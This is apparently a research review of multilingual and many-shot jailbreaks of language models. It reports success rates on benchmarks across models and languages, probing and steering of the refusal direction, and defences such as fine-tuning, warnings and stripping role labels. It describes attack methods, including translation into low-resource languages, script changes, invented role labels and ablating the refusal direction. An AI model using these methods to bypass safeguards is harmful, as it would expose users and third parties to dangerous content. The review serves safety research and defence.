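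Pernisi and colleagues changed the role labels as well as the language, which also makes it harder to isolate the effect of translation. They acknowledge that they did not examine how the prompt's format affected the results. Format could matter a lot, because Llama 3 8B and a Mistral 7B model gave many more harmful replies when Jiang and colleagues removed the chat template. Pernisi and colleagues do not say whether they put their Italian dialogues inside each model's chat template. If they did not, the missing template could explain much of the high rate at one shot.

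It is also unclear what "one shot" means here. The researchers built each prompt from the last k pairs in a set and used the final pair as the test question, with its answer removed. Taken literally, this description means that a one-shot prompt contained no completed example, and 68% would be the success rate for prompts containing only a single request in Italian.

A better experiment would use the same dialogues in English and Italian, each with the usual labels and with question-and-answer labels, starting from zero examples. The effect of language would then be the difference between English and Italian under equivalent labels.

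Pernisi and colleagues also measured negative log-likelihood, divided by the number of tokens in the answer. This corrects for longer translations having a higher total, but the averages still aren't fully comparable across languages, so success rates are a safer way to compare languages. If a tokeniser splits an Italian word into several pieces, the later pieces are often easy to predict from the first, which lowers the average.

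The two Qwen models gave the fewest unsafe answers. Pernisi and colleagues suggest that the models' multilingual design may protect them. That is possible, but Qwen was the only explicitly multilingual family tested, and its safety training may also have differed from the others' in many ways.

### Early tests of translated requests

In 2023, translation alone was enough to get past GPT-4's safeguards. Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. The success rate rose from under 1% in English to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any of several low-resource languages, so it is higher than the rate for any one of them. For high-resource languages the rate stayed below 15%, according to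 *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a 2026 review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues.

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* also reports that GPT-4 wrote these languages well enough to produce harmful content, although models generally perform worse in them. An attacker didn't need to know the language, because public translation tools already covered dozens of low-resource languages. The result fits mismatched generalization well if GPT-4's safety training included few refusals in these languages.

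Around the same time, Deng and colleagues created MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. They found that prompts in low-resource languages drew harmful content about three times as often as those in high-resource languages. *Minionese* (2026) notes that this held both for deliberate attacks and for unintentional cases, in which people ask in their own language. Mixing languages within one prompt also worked in a test cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, succeeding 67% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 40% on GPT-4.

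### Results for newer models

Translating a single request now works much less often on many commercial models. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, on 47 well-translated MultiJail requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, with English for comparison. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, reaching 17% in isiZulu and 13% in Swahili. Every model was safest in English. The differences between languages in the rate of harmful answers were not statistically significant, although a test with 47 requests could easily miss a small effect.

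The order of the languages was different when the researchers spread harmful aims over several messages. These attacks succeeded 73% of the time in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in isiZulu and 46% in isiXhosa. Translating the conversations from English therefore did not make the attacks more successful.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, isiXhosa and Yoruba. For one part of the benchmark, native speakers corrected machine translations of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, an English test set. GPT-4.1 then classified each reply as harmful, a refusal, or a "deflection" that was neither, usually because the tested model seemed not to understand. The table gives the percentages of harmful replies and refusals for this part, with the results for the seven African languages averaged.

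| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 15 | 95 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3 | 99 | 93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 32 | 98 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 8 | 96 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 4 | 94 | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 8 | 86 | 86 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 18 | 92 | 73 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 | 19 | 100 | 69 |

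Harmful answers became more common in every model except Grok 4.3, but the increase varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave equally few harmful answers in English, yet Haiku gave about seven times as many as Opus in the African languages. Haiku's rate ranged from 8% in Amharic to 58% in Yoruba. GPT-5.2 still refused 93% of the translated requests, so a request can be very different from typical English safety data and still not get a harmful answer.

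Akinode and colleagues conclude that African languages mainly increase deflections, based on a larger set of requests that includes some about African places and institutions. Across 16 models, harmful answers rose only from 15.8% in English to 17.2% in African languages, while refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7% and deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate in English (2.1%) and African languages (2.4%), but its refusals fell from 76% to 54%.

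How the researchers selected requests may explain why translation had so little effect on harmful answers in the larger set. That set includes 343 requests that people wrote in English, from which the researchers had removed those that GPT-5.2 easily refused. The remaining requests were therefore unusually effective in English, so translation had less room to make them more effective. On these requests, Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers 20% of the time in English and about 12% in the African languages. The 100 JailbreakBench requests did not go through this filter, so they are better evidence of translation's effect.

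Some models give harmful answers more often in English than in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the MultiJail requests on 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, ten times each. In 22 configurations, the rate of harmful answers was highest in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations, which had an average rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

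The 22 configurations represent far fewer than 22 models, because the researchers tested most models at several randomness settings. But Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's replies, so a failure to understand the requests doesn't explain the Grok results. If models were simply less safe in languages with less safety data, English should have been the safest language for every model family. A developer may have trained refusals weakly in all languages, in which case the model's greater fluency in English could make its harmful answers more complete in English.

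*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government institutes, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with participants from seven other countries and the European Union. They tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English and nine other languages. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. Each language came within about 10 to 15% of English.

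The gap between languages depended on the kind of harm. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest, and for at least one of the models only about half the replies were acceptable in Japanese, Korean or Swahili. Japanese and Korean are not low-resource languages, so dividing languages into high- and low-resource misses some of the failures. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages, trailing the best language by about 8% and 14%.

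Some recent tests found much higher rates of harmful answers after translation. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Among requests that a model had handled safely in English, the average share that got unsafe answers in translation ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. These figures exclude requests that already got unsafe answers in English, so they also leave out any that became safer when translated.

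The rate at which a model answers translated requests that it refused in English needs a baseline, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose a model randomly answers 30% of harmful requests in every language. It would then answer about 30% of the requests it had refused in English when they were translated, even though language had no effect. Repeating the requests in English would show how many responses change by chance.

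The ranking of models is also unstable. Migone found that nine of the ten models changed rank when the calculation conditioned on English safety in different ways, even though the replies were the same. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compared US English with Mexican Spanish on four leading models that accept images and text, and found that their order also changed with the language. A model's rank in English is therefore a poor guide to its relative safety in other languages.

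The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in low-resource languages and mixed-language prompts. Anthropic notes in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. The card's summary reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but that result is not broken down by language.

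### How reliable are the rates?

A mistranslated request may no longer ask for anything harmful, or may make no sense. Either would make a model look safe for the wrong reason. A translation can also turn a harmful request into a vaguer one that the model has less reason to refuse. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate such problems from a general weakness in a language, using a statistical model borrowed from educational testing:

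P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)])

The function σ converts the result to a probability. The term θⱼ is the general safety of model j, and δⱼₗ is how much that changes in language l. The opposing terms are βᵢ, how hard prompt i is to handle safely in English; γₗ, the added difficulty of the language; and τᵢₗ, any further difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor αᵢ measures how well the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. A badly translated prompt should have an unusual τ, even if the other prompts in that language do not.

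Differences in translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values. Poor translation can therefore ruin individual test items, but it explains little of the overall gap between languages.

That conclusion applies to MultiJail, which has human translations, and machine translation could distort the prompts more. The study of longer conversations attributed its low success rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu to poor translation, and those rates rose when native speakers took over. But the English rate rose even more, by 15 percentage points, although English needed no translation. The speakers' skill at adapting the conversation could therefore account for the whole increase in isiXhosa and isiZulu.

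Mistakes by the models used as judges are a larger problem. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 1,500 replies in six African languages as harmful, refused or deflected. GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority label 80% of the time in Swahili, but only 61% in Yoruba, 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. Newer judges were little better overall. Gemini 3.5 agreed with the speakers on 70% of replies and Claude Opus 5 on 68%, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1.

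GPT-4.1 may also have missed many harmful answers. Native speakers classed 26% of GPT-5.2's replies as harmful, while GPT-4.1 classed 9% as harmful across the full set of requests in the same languages. For GPT-4o, the figures were 47% and 24%. The speakers saw only 50 requests per language, so some of the difference may come from the choice of requests, but their rate was higher for all five models they assessed. The rates for newer models in the table above could therefore be too low. Without the same check in English, it is hard to know how much these misses reduced the measured gap between languages.

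In the joint government exercise, the automated judge's ratings differed from the human annotators' on 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the judge had passed a reply that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's labels matched those of human evaluators on 93% to 97% of replies. They used two labels, safe and unsafe, which makes agreement easier than with three. They also had native speakers for only three languages and relied on Google Translate for the others, so their check would probably miss some errors a native speaker would notice.

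A judge can also wrongly flag safe text in an unfamiliar language. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small safety classifier flagged none of the replies to 75 English prompts as unsafe, but flagged 35 of 375 replies in five other languages. The result would be the same if every reply were safe and the classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of those outside English. The researchers checked for translation errors, which changed the rates by at most 2.4 percentage points, but they did not check the classifier.

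Studies also differ in how they count incoherent answers. Pernisi and colleagues' classifier treated nonsense as safe, so Gemma 2B appeared to become safer at 32 shots when it had actually started to produce nonsense. In the joint exercise, acceptable replies had to be relevant, so nonsense could count against a model, although the annotators later added a "not applicable" label for unclear cases.

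The choice can reverse a comparison between languages. Akinode and colleagues had native speakers assess five models, and the replies across all five were divided as follows.

| Language | Refused | Harmful | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% |

The models were safer in Amharic than in Swahili if deflections count as safe (78% of replies compared with 71%), but far less safe if only refusals count (15% compared with 62%). When deflections are excluded, 59% of the remaining replies were harmful in Amharic and 32% in Swahili. This last measure comes closest to showing what a model does with a request it has understood. But it would be misleading if the model understood harmful and harmless requests to different degrees, or if the requests it understood were easier to refuse.

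Akinode and colleagues also translated 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41% of these in English and only about 24% in six African languages, while its deflections rose from 12% to 39%. Because translation made Haiku refuse less even on harmless requests, its lower refusal rate on harmful ones may come partly from a general difficulty with these languages.

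## When a translated request succeeds, did the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

A model that refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Swahili may not have recognised the Swahili version as harmful, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. The replies look the same in both cases, so researchers have searched the model's activations for the difference.

### What each account predicts

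If the model misses the harm, its activations for harmful and harmless requests in that language should overlap, and a probe trained to tell them apart should do little better than chance. Pushing the activations towards refusal might still make the model refuse, but it would refuse harmless requests about as often as harmful ones.

If the model detects the harm but doesn't act on it, a probe should be accurate even on the harmful requests that the model answers. An intervention guided by the probe should then make the model refuse harmful requests again without making it refuse harmless ones.

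A model may also detect harm only weakly, which falls between missing it and failing to act on it. Suppose the model refuses whenever a harm score exceeds 1.5. In English, harmful requests average 3 and harmless ones 0, with a standard deviation of 1, so the model refuses 93% of the harmful ones. If every score is 2.5 lower in another language, it refuses only 16% of them. Yet a randomly chosen harmful request still scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98% of the time, as in English. A probe can therefore separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly even when the model rarely refuses the harmful ones.

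Translated prompts can be out of distribution whether the model misses the harm or fails to act on it. A model that misses the harm may have seen too little of the language in pretraining to understand the request. If the model understands the request but fails to act on the harm, mismatched generalization fits better. Probes and interventions can't confirm either kind of gap in the training data without a search of that data.

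### Measuring the refusal direction

Much of this research relies on the refusal direction, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, measured in several languages. They used Google Translate to put a set of English requests into 13 other languages, and called the result PolyRefuse. For each language they studied, they subtracted a model's average activation for 128 harmless requests from its average for 128 harmful ones. The difference, r, gives one candidate direction for every layer and every template token after the request. The researchers chose the candidate whose removal most reduced the model's tendency to begin its reply with a word typical of refusals, such as "Sorry". To remove a direction, they subtracted the part of each activation x that lies along it:

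x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1. They removed r̂ at every layer and token. To encourage refusals, they instead added a multiple of r̂ at a single layer.

Before calculating the refusal direction r, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. Because r is based on harmful requests that the model tended to refuse, we may learn little from it about the ones that succeeded.

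### One direction, but weaker separation

Removing the English direction made models from four families much more likely to answer harmful requests in every language tested. Removing directions from German, Chinese or Thai also worked, raising compliance to about 90% or more in languages where the models normally refused. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

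If the direction is shared, something else must explain why translated requests succeed. Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and distinct, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The table lists these scores with the share of harmful requests each model answered.

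| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, separation | Llama 3.1 8B, answered | Gemma 2 9B, separation | Gemma 2 9B, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

Both models separated harmful requests from harmless ones best in English, as measured by silhouette score. On Gemma, the language with the worst separation also had the highest rate of harmful answers. Llama didn't follow this pattern. Its separation score was better in Yoruba than in German, but it answered 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Wang and colleagues say that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. If so, the silhouette score doesn't reliably measure how well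 a model separates the two.

They also found that the harmful requests a model answered lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones it refused. Shifting the answered requests towards the refused ones made the model refuse most of them. This result fits both accounts, because a request could lie in between if the model was unsure whether it was harmful or if it registered the harm too weakly to refuse.

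Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the tests on Qwen2.5 14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and found a closer link between separation and refusal. The model answered 5% of harmful requests in English (silhouette score 0.36), 25% in Belarusian (0.17), 92% in Tajik (0.07) and 88% in Bashkir (0.05). Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 43% in Tajik and 41% in Bashkir.

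These results suggest that the model missed the harm, though the evidence has two weaknesses. Ivanova took the main measurements at layer 30, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction was most similar to it around layers 20 to 25. The model may therefore represent harm in these languages at other layers. The translations also came from Google, and no native speaker checked them. If they were garbled, harmful and harmless requests would be hard to tell apart even if the model could detect harm in those languages.

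### The case for a failure to act

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that models often detect harm in requests they still answer. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models refused 88% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but 44% in six low-resource ones (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba).

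The researchers calculated a single harm direction from pooled data for the ten high-resource languages and scored each request by its position along that direction. The AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above the 0.5 expected by chance. In low-resource languages, harmful requests scored lower on average, and the models had to be steered more strongly along the direction to reach their highest refusal rates.

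A uniform drop in scores, as in the example above, can't be the whole explanation. It would also make refusals of harmless requests rarer, but those refusals rose from about 1% to 10%. Yoruba accounts for part of the rise, and the AI judge tended to count too many replies as refusals. Still, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its behaviour did not distinguish between them.

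Aziz and colleagues then tested whether they could use the harm signal to correct the model's refusals. They trained a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. If the classifier flagged a request as harmful, they added the harm direction while the model replied, and otherwise they removed it. On average, refusals of harmful requests in the low-resource languages rose from 44% to 67%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 10% to 13%. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed.

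The table shows the gap between the two refusal rates, in percentage points. The last column shows the share of the remaining failures in which the classifier flagged the request but the model didn't refuse.

| Model | Gap before | Gap without target-language examples | Gap with examples | Failures after a correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 67.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 6.3% |
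| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 | 50.3% |

Qwen and Gemma improved without any target-language examples, which is good evidence that they carry a usable harm signal across languages. Llama became less selective without those examples, so its signal needed recalibrating first.

Of the requests that still got through, the classifier had missed nearly all on Gemma but had flagged most on Qwen, where the push failed to produce a refusal. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of all harmful requests to Qwen, and 52% of all harmful requests were flagged but not refused. Some of these replies may have been useless to an attacker, because the judge was instructed to count garbled text as a non-refusal unless it clearly declined.

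Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete absence of harm information can't explain many of the failures, which is a weaker claim than their paper's title makes. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that the direction separated low-resource requests "nearly as well as high-resource ones". In the current version, they omit this claim and allow that some languages may need new training to represent harm better.

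The choice of requests may also have made the probes look better than they were. PolyRefuse takes its harmful requests from safety benchmarks and its harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The two sets differ in topic and style, so a probe could separate them without detecting harm. The researchers later tested classifiers on harmful requests that native speakers had written or edited in Indonesian and related languages, but still took the harmless requests from PolyRefuse. The best classifier for each model reached a balanced accuracy of 71% to 90%.

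### Different attacks, different failures

*Minionese* uses a better-controlled set of requests. Each of its 385 harmful requests has a harmless counterpart with the same structure and similar length that differs only in the harmful phrases. The study tests Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B in 18 languages, divided into four groups from high- to low-resource. It compares four ways of changing a request and proposes different explanations for them.

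| Change | Where it worked best | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Lower-resource languages | Harm signal too weak to trigger refusal, or missing in the lowest-resource languages |
| Repeated machine translation | Lower-resource languages, with some gains over plain translation in better-resourced ones | Much the same as for translation |
| Mixing English with another language | Fairly effective across all groups | Disrupted identification of the language |
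| Writing the language in another script | Several languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Korean | Harm signal lost before it can trigger refusal |

For plain translation, the answer depended on the language. In the three better-resourced language groups, which included Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, probes detected harm with an AUROC of at least 0.85, even where the models often gave harmful answers. This fits a failure to act on the harm. In the lowest-resource group, probe accuracy fell, approaching chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the later layers, which fits the models missing the harm.

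The evidence for the other explanations is weaker. The study plotted probe accuracy and separation for plain translation, so its explanations for mixed languages and changed scripts are based largely on where those attacks succeeded. After filtering out very short replies and those with obvious language or encoding problems, the study counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. If a model misread Korean in Latin letters and gave a fluent but irrelevant answer, that would count as a success. The success rate of up to 99% for Korean may therefore include many harmless replies.

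*Minionese* classifies most failures as "mixed", meaning that both the harm signal and the refusal signal were weak. It found no cases in which the harm signal was strong but refusal was suppressed. Because the harm signal was weak in most failures, these results are closer to the lower harm scores that Aziz and colleagues found than the contrast between missing the harm and failing to act suggests. *Minionese* acknowledges that its evidence is correlational.

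### Do the studies really disagree?

Wang and colleagues, Aziz and colleagues and *Minionese* all tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and Yoruba is the only low-resource language that all three studied. For Yoruba, Aziz and colleagues found a readable harm signal, while *Minionese* found that probes performed close to chance. Both findings could be right. Aziz and colleagues measured the signal at layer 10 of Llama and layer 15 of Qwen, whereas the probes in *Minionese* did worst in later layers, so the signal might be present midway through the model and fade before the reply. Alternatively, the matched pairs in *Minionese* may have removed differences in topic that helped Aziz and colleagues' probe.

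A sharper conflict comes from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers corrected their translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and the researchers calculated how much of the English direction each language retained:

retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

The share for literal translations was below 10% in 11 of the 12 model-language combinations in the main results, and negative in six. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%.

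A small positive share is compatible with an accurate probe. If the average gap between harmful and harmless requests along this direction is 10 in English and 0.5 in Twi, Twi retains 5% of the English gap. The harmful and harmless Twi requests will still barely overlap if scores vary little within each group. A negative share is harder to reconcile with an accurate probe, because it means harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones. For Qwen2.5 in Amharic, the share was −1.2% at layer 16, one layer away from where Aziz and colleagues found a signal well above chance.

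The two studies used different requests, and Aziz and colleagues derived their direction from ten languages instead of English alone. Oppong and colleagues also warn that models split Amharic into many fragments, which may distort the measurements. They interpret their results as showing that the models understand the concepts but fail to connect them to safety mechanisms, but a weak or negative harm signal could equally mean that the models missed the harm.

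A direct comparison would run the same matched requests, translated by native speakers, through the same models. At every layer, it would test one probe trained in English and another trained in the target language. If only the second probe worked, the model would be representing harm differently than it does in English. Researchers would also need to report accuracy separately for the requests the model answered, since a good overall score could come mostly from those it refused. Asking the model to translate each request back into English would help identify requests it hadn't understood.

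### Why successful steering doesn't reveal the cause

Restoring refusals by changing a model's activations shows that the model can refuse, but not whether it originally missed the harm or failed to act on it. Suppose the refusal signal is g × h, where h is how strongly the model registers harm and g is how strongly this feeds into refusal. The model refuses when the signal exceeds 1. A model that mostly misses the harm might have h = 0.5 and g = 1, while one that fails to act on it might have h = 2 and g = 0.25. Both signals are 0.5, so neither model refuses, and adding 0.6 to the signal makes both refuse.

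*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* describes an intervention of this kind. It holds a model's activations to the English refusal direction while the model handles requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala or Hausa. According to the paper, the refusal mechanism is present but fails to activate. That may be true, but the intervention supplies the refusal signal from outside, so it could work whether or not the model had noticed the harm.

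*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that removing selected weights made models give fewer harmful answers to translated requests in every language tested, including English. Because the reduction wasn't limited to other languages, it does little to explain why models are less safe in them.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, restored refusals in two ways in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They tested matched harmful and harmless requests. Adding a harm direction at a middle layer, at every step of the reply, made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size restored about 13% of refusals. The second method, halving the output of an attention block in the final layer, restored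 54% of refusals with almost no effect on harmless requests. These successes alone don't show whether the model originally answered because its harm signal was weak, because that block suppressed refusal too strongly, or for some other reason.

Their better evidence for a failure to act comes from comparing the harm directions. At a middle layer, the directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90, so the model represented harm similarly across them. The English direction was longer, at 37 compared with 22 to 25, which suggests a weaker signal in the other languages. The model reasons before it answers, mostly in English script even when the request is in an Indian language, so these results may not apply to models that reply directly.

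A stronger causal test would change the harm scores in both directions. If lower scores cause the failures in Swahili, then lowering the scores of English requests by the same amount should make the model answer them about as often as it answers the Swahili ones, and raising each Swahili request's score to match its English version should bring refusals up to the English rate. If either change had a much smaller effect, lower scores could not be the full explanation.

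## Can varied training or removing the labels stop these prompts?

If altered labels work because of a gap in safety training, developers should be able to close it by training on more formats, so trying this tests the hypothesis. Developers can also strip the real labels from users' text, which tests how much the attack relies on those labels.

### Training on the attack itself

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, then tested it on prompts with up to 30. Harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but each added example still helped the attacker about as much as before the fine-tuning.

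Anil and colleagues got the same result with reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0. The training prompts again contained up to ten examples, and a scoring model penalised harmful replies. Using the attack in up to half of the training prompts made no qualitative difference, and the floor K did not shift noticeably. They conclude that an effective defence should flatten the slope or raise K, because otherwise an attacker can compensate with a longer prompt.

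Fine-tuning taught the model the harmless replies. By the end, adding harmless examples to the prompt no longer made those replies more likely. Harmful examples still had their usual effect, so the model replied more safely by default but could still pick up the harmful pattern from the prompt.

Warning the model about jailbreaks was a much simpler defence and worked better. In a test on the deception category with 205 harmful examples in the prompt, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with no defence. Putting warnings before and after the prompt cut this to 2%, while putting examples of refusals at the start only cut it to 54%. So the model could still refuse after 205 harmful examples if it was warned. Anil and colleagues left the warning's effect on harmless requests to future work.

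Refusal examples may work better at the end of a prompt. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add one harmful request and its refusal after the attacker's final request. They report that this substantially reduces the attack's success on open and commercial models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they also found that the activations for the same harmful request moved gradually towards those of harmless requests as the number of harmful examples grew from 1 to 16. They argue that each harmful example acts like a small step of harmful fine-tuning, and that the added refusal acts like a step in the opposite direction.

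The second half of this explanation is doubtful. A model that processes text from left to right has already computed the activations for the request by the time it reaches the added refusal, so the refusal can't move them back. It can only affect the text that follows, perhaps by giving the model a recent refusal to copy.

The wording of a safety instruction may also affect whether examples in a prompt make replies more or less safe. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that adding a few examples raised the rate of safe replies by up to 4.5% when the system prompt described the model as a safe assistant, but lowered it by up to 21.2% when the system prompt gave the model the task of answering safely.

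### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Their roughly 4,000 training examples included many-shot attacks, ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles. Each attack contained either 8 to 65 insulting exchanges or 8 to 49 answers to harmful questions, then ended with a reply in which the assistant behaved well. The researchers computed the loss only on that final reply.

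Half of the attacks used Llama's real labels. The other half put the whole invented dialogue inside a single user message, with labels the researchers chose at random from a set of plausible ones. These labels varied between prompts and sometimes within a prompt.

The researchers tested the model on new insult prompts and on three sets of harmful questions, two of them from sources they had not used in training. The prompts had 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of questions. The table gives the percentage of inappropriate replies. A range means that the two AI judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, gave different figures.

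| Test set | Real labels, before | Real labels, after | Invented labels, before | Invented labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 (same source as training) | 44–46 | 2 | 1 | 2–3 |
| Harmful questions 2 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful questions 3 | 21–22 | 4 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Insults | 96–97 | 0–3 | 54–73 | 1–2 |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the attack at these lengths. With real labels, the line for harmful answers became flat or rose slightly on the insults and the two new sets of questions. It still fell on the first set, with a slope of −0.011. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work on that set at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the context window they used, but it would fit in Llama 3.1 8B, which Kim and colleagues gave prompts of about 128,000 tokens.

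The training did little damage to the model's other abilities. On OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer harmless requests that looked harmful than the original model did, and it refused harmful requests at least as often. It also matched the original on a test of in-context learning, in which the prompt showed up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each followed by the matching sequence of "even" and "odd". In long harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies when they saw both, but they rated the two models' replies appropriate equally often.

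Ackerman and Panickssery also tried computing the loss on the fake assistant's harmful replies inside the user's message. This flattened the slopes very well, but they abandoned it as too dangerous because it trained the model to predict harmful text.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is the length of the attacks. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, so many of their test attacks were longer than any the model had seen in training. Ackerman and Panickssery tested almost entirely within the range of lengths they trained on. Their model may have learned to resist only attacks of familiar length, and nobody has tested it on much longer ones.

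However, length is probably not the whole explanation. If the Claude model had learned to resist up to ten examples, its line should have stayed flat until ten and then fallen, but Anil and colleagues describe no such bend.

A flatter line could also come from a higher floor instead of a lower α. On a log-log plot, the slope at n examples is

−α × C n^(−α) / (C n^(−α) + K)

If training raised K from zero until it equalled the first term of the power law, the line would become half as steep with no change in α. Ackerman and Panickssery fitted straight lines, which can't distinguish a higher K from a smaller α. Neither change can make the line rise while α stays positive, but the line clearly rose on the second set of harmful questions, where the slope reached +0.010. More harmful examples made a harmful answer less likely on that set. The model may have learned to treat a run of such examples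 as a sign of an attack.

The models' earlier training may also have differed. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had already fine-tuned Llama 3 models on safe replies that followed unsafe examples. If the version that Ackerman and Panickssery used had received this training, their 4,000 examples may have strengthened an existing defence. The Claude models may not have had comparable training.

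Varied labels might also have helped by preventing the model from linking good behaviour to one format. To find out, a researcher would need to train a second copy of the model on the same attacks with only the real labels. The test labels should also come from a separate set, since randomly chosen labels could otherwise appear in both training and testing.

### Removing the real labels

A company that hosts a model can strip the model's real role labels from user input, which forces an attacker to invent others. On the three sets of harmful questions, this cut inappropriate replies from between 21% and 46% to 1% or less, without any fine-tuning. The slopes also flattened to −0.022, −0.003 and −0.007.

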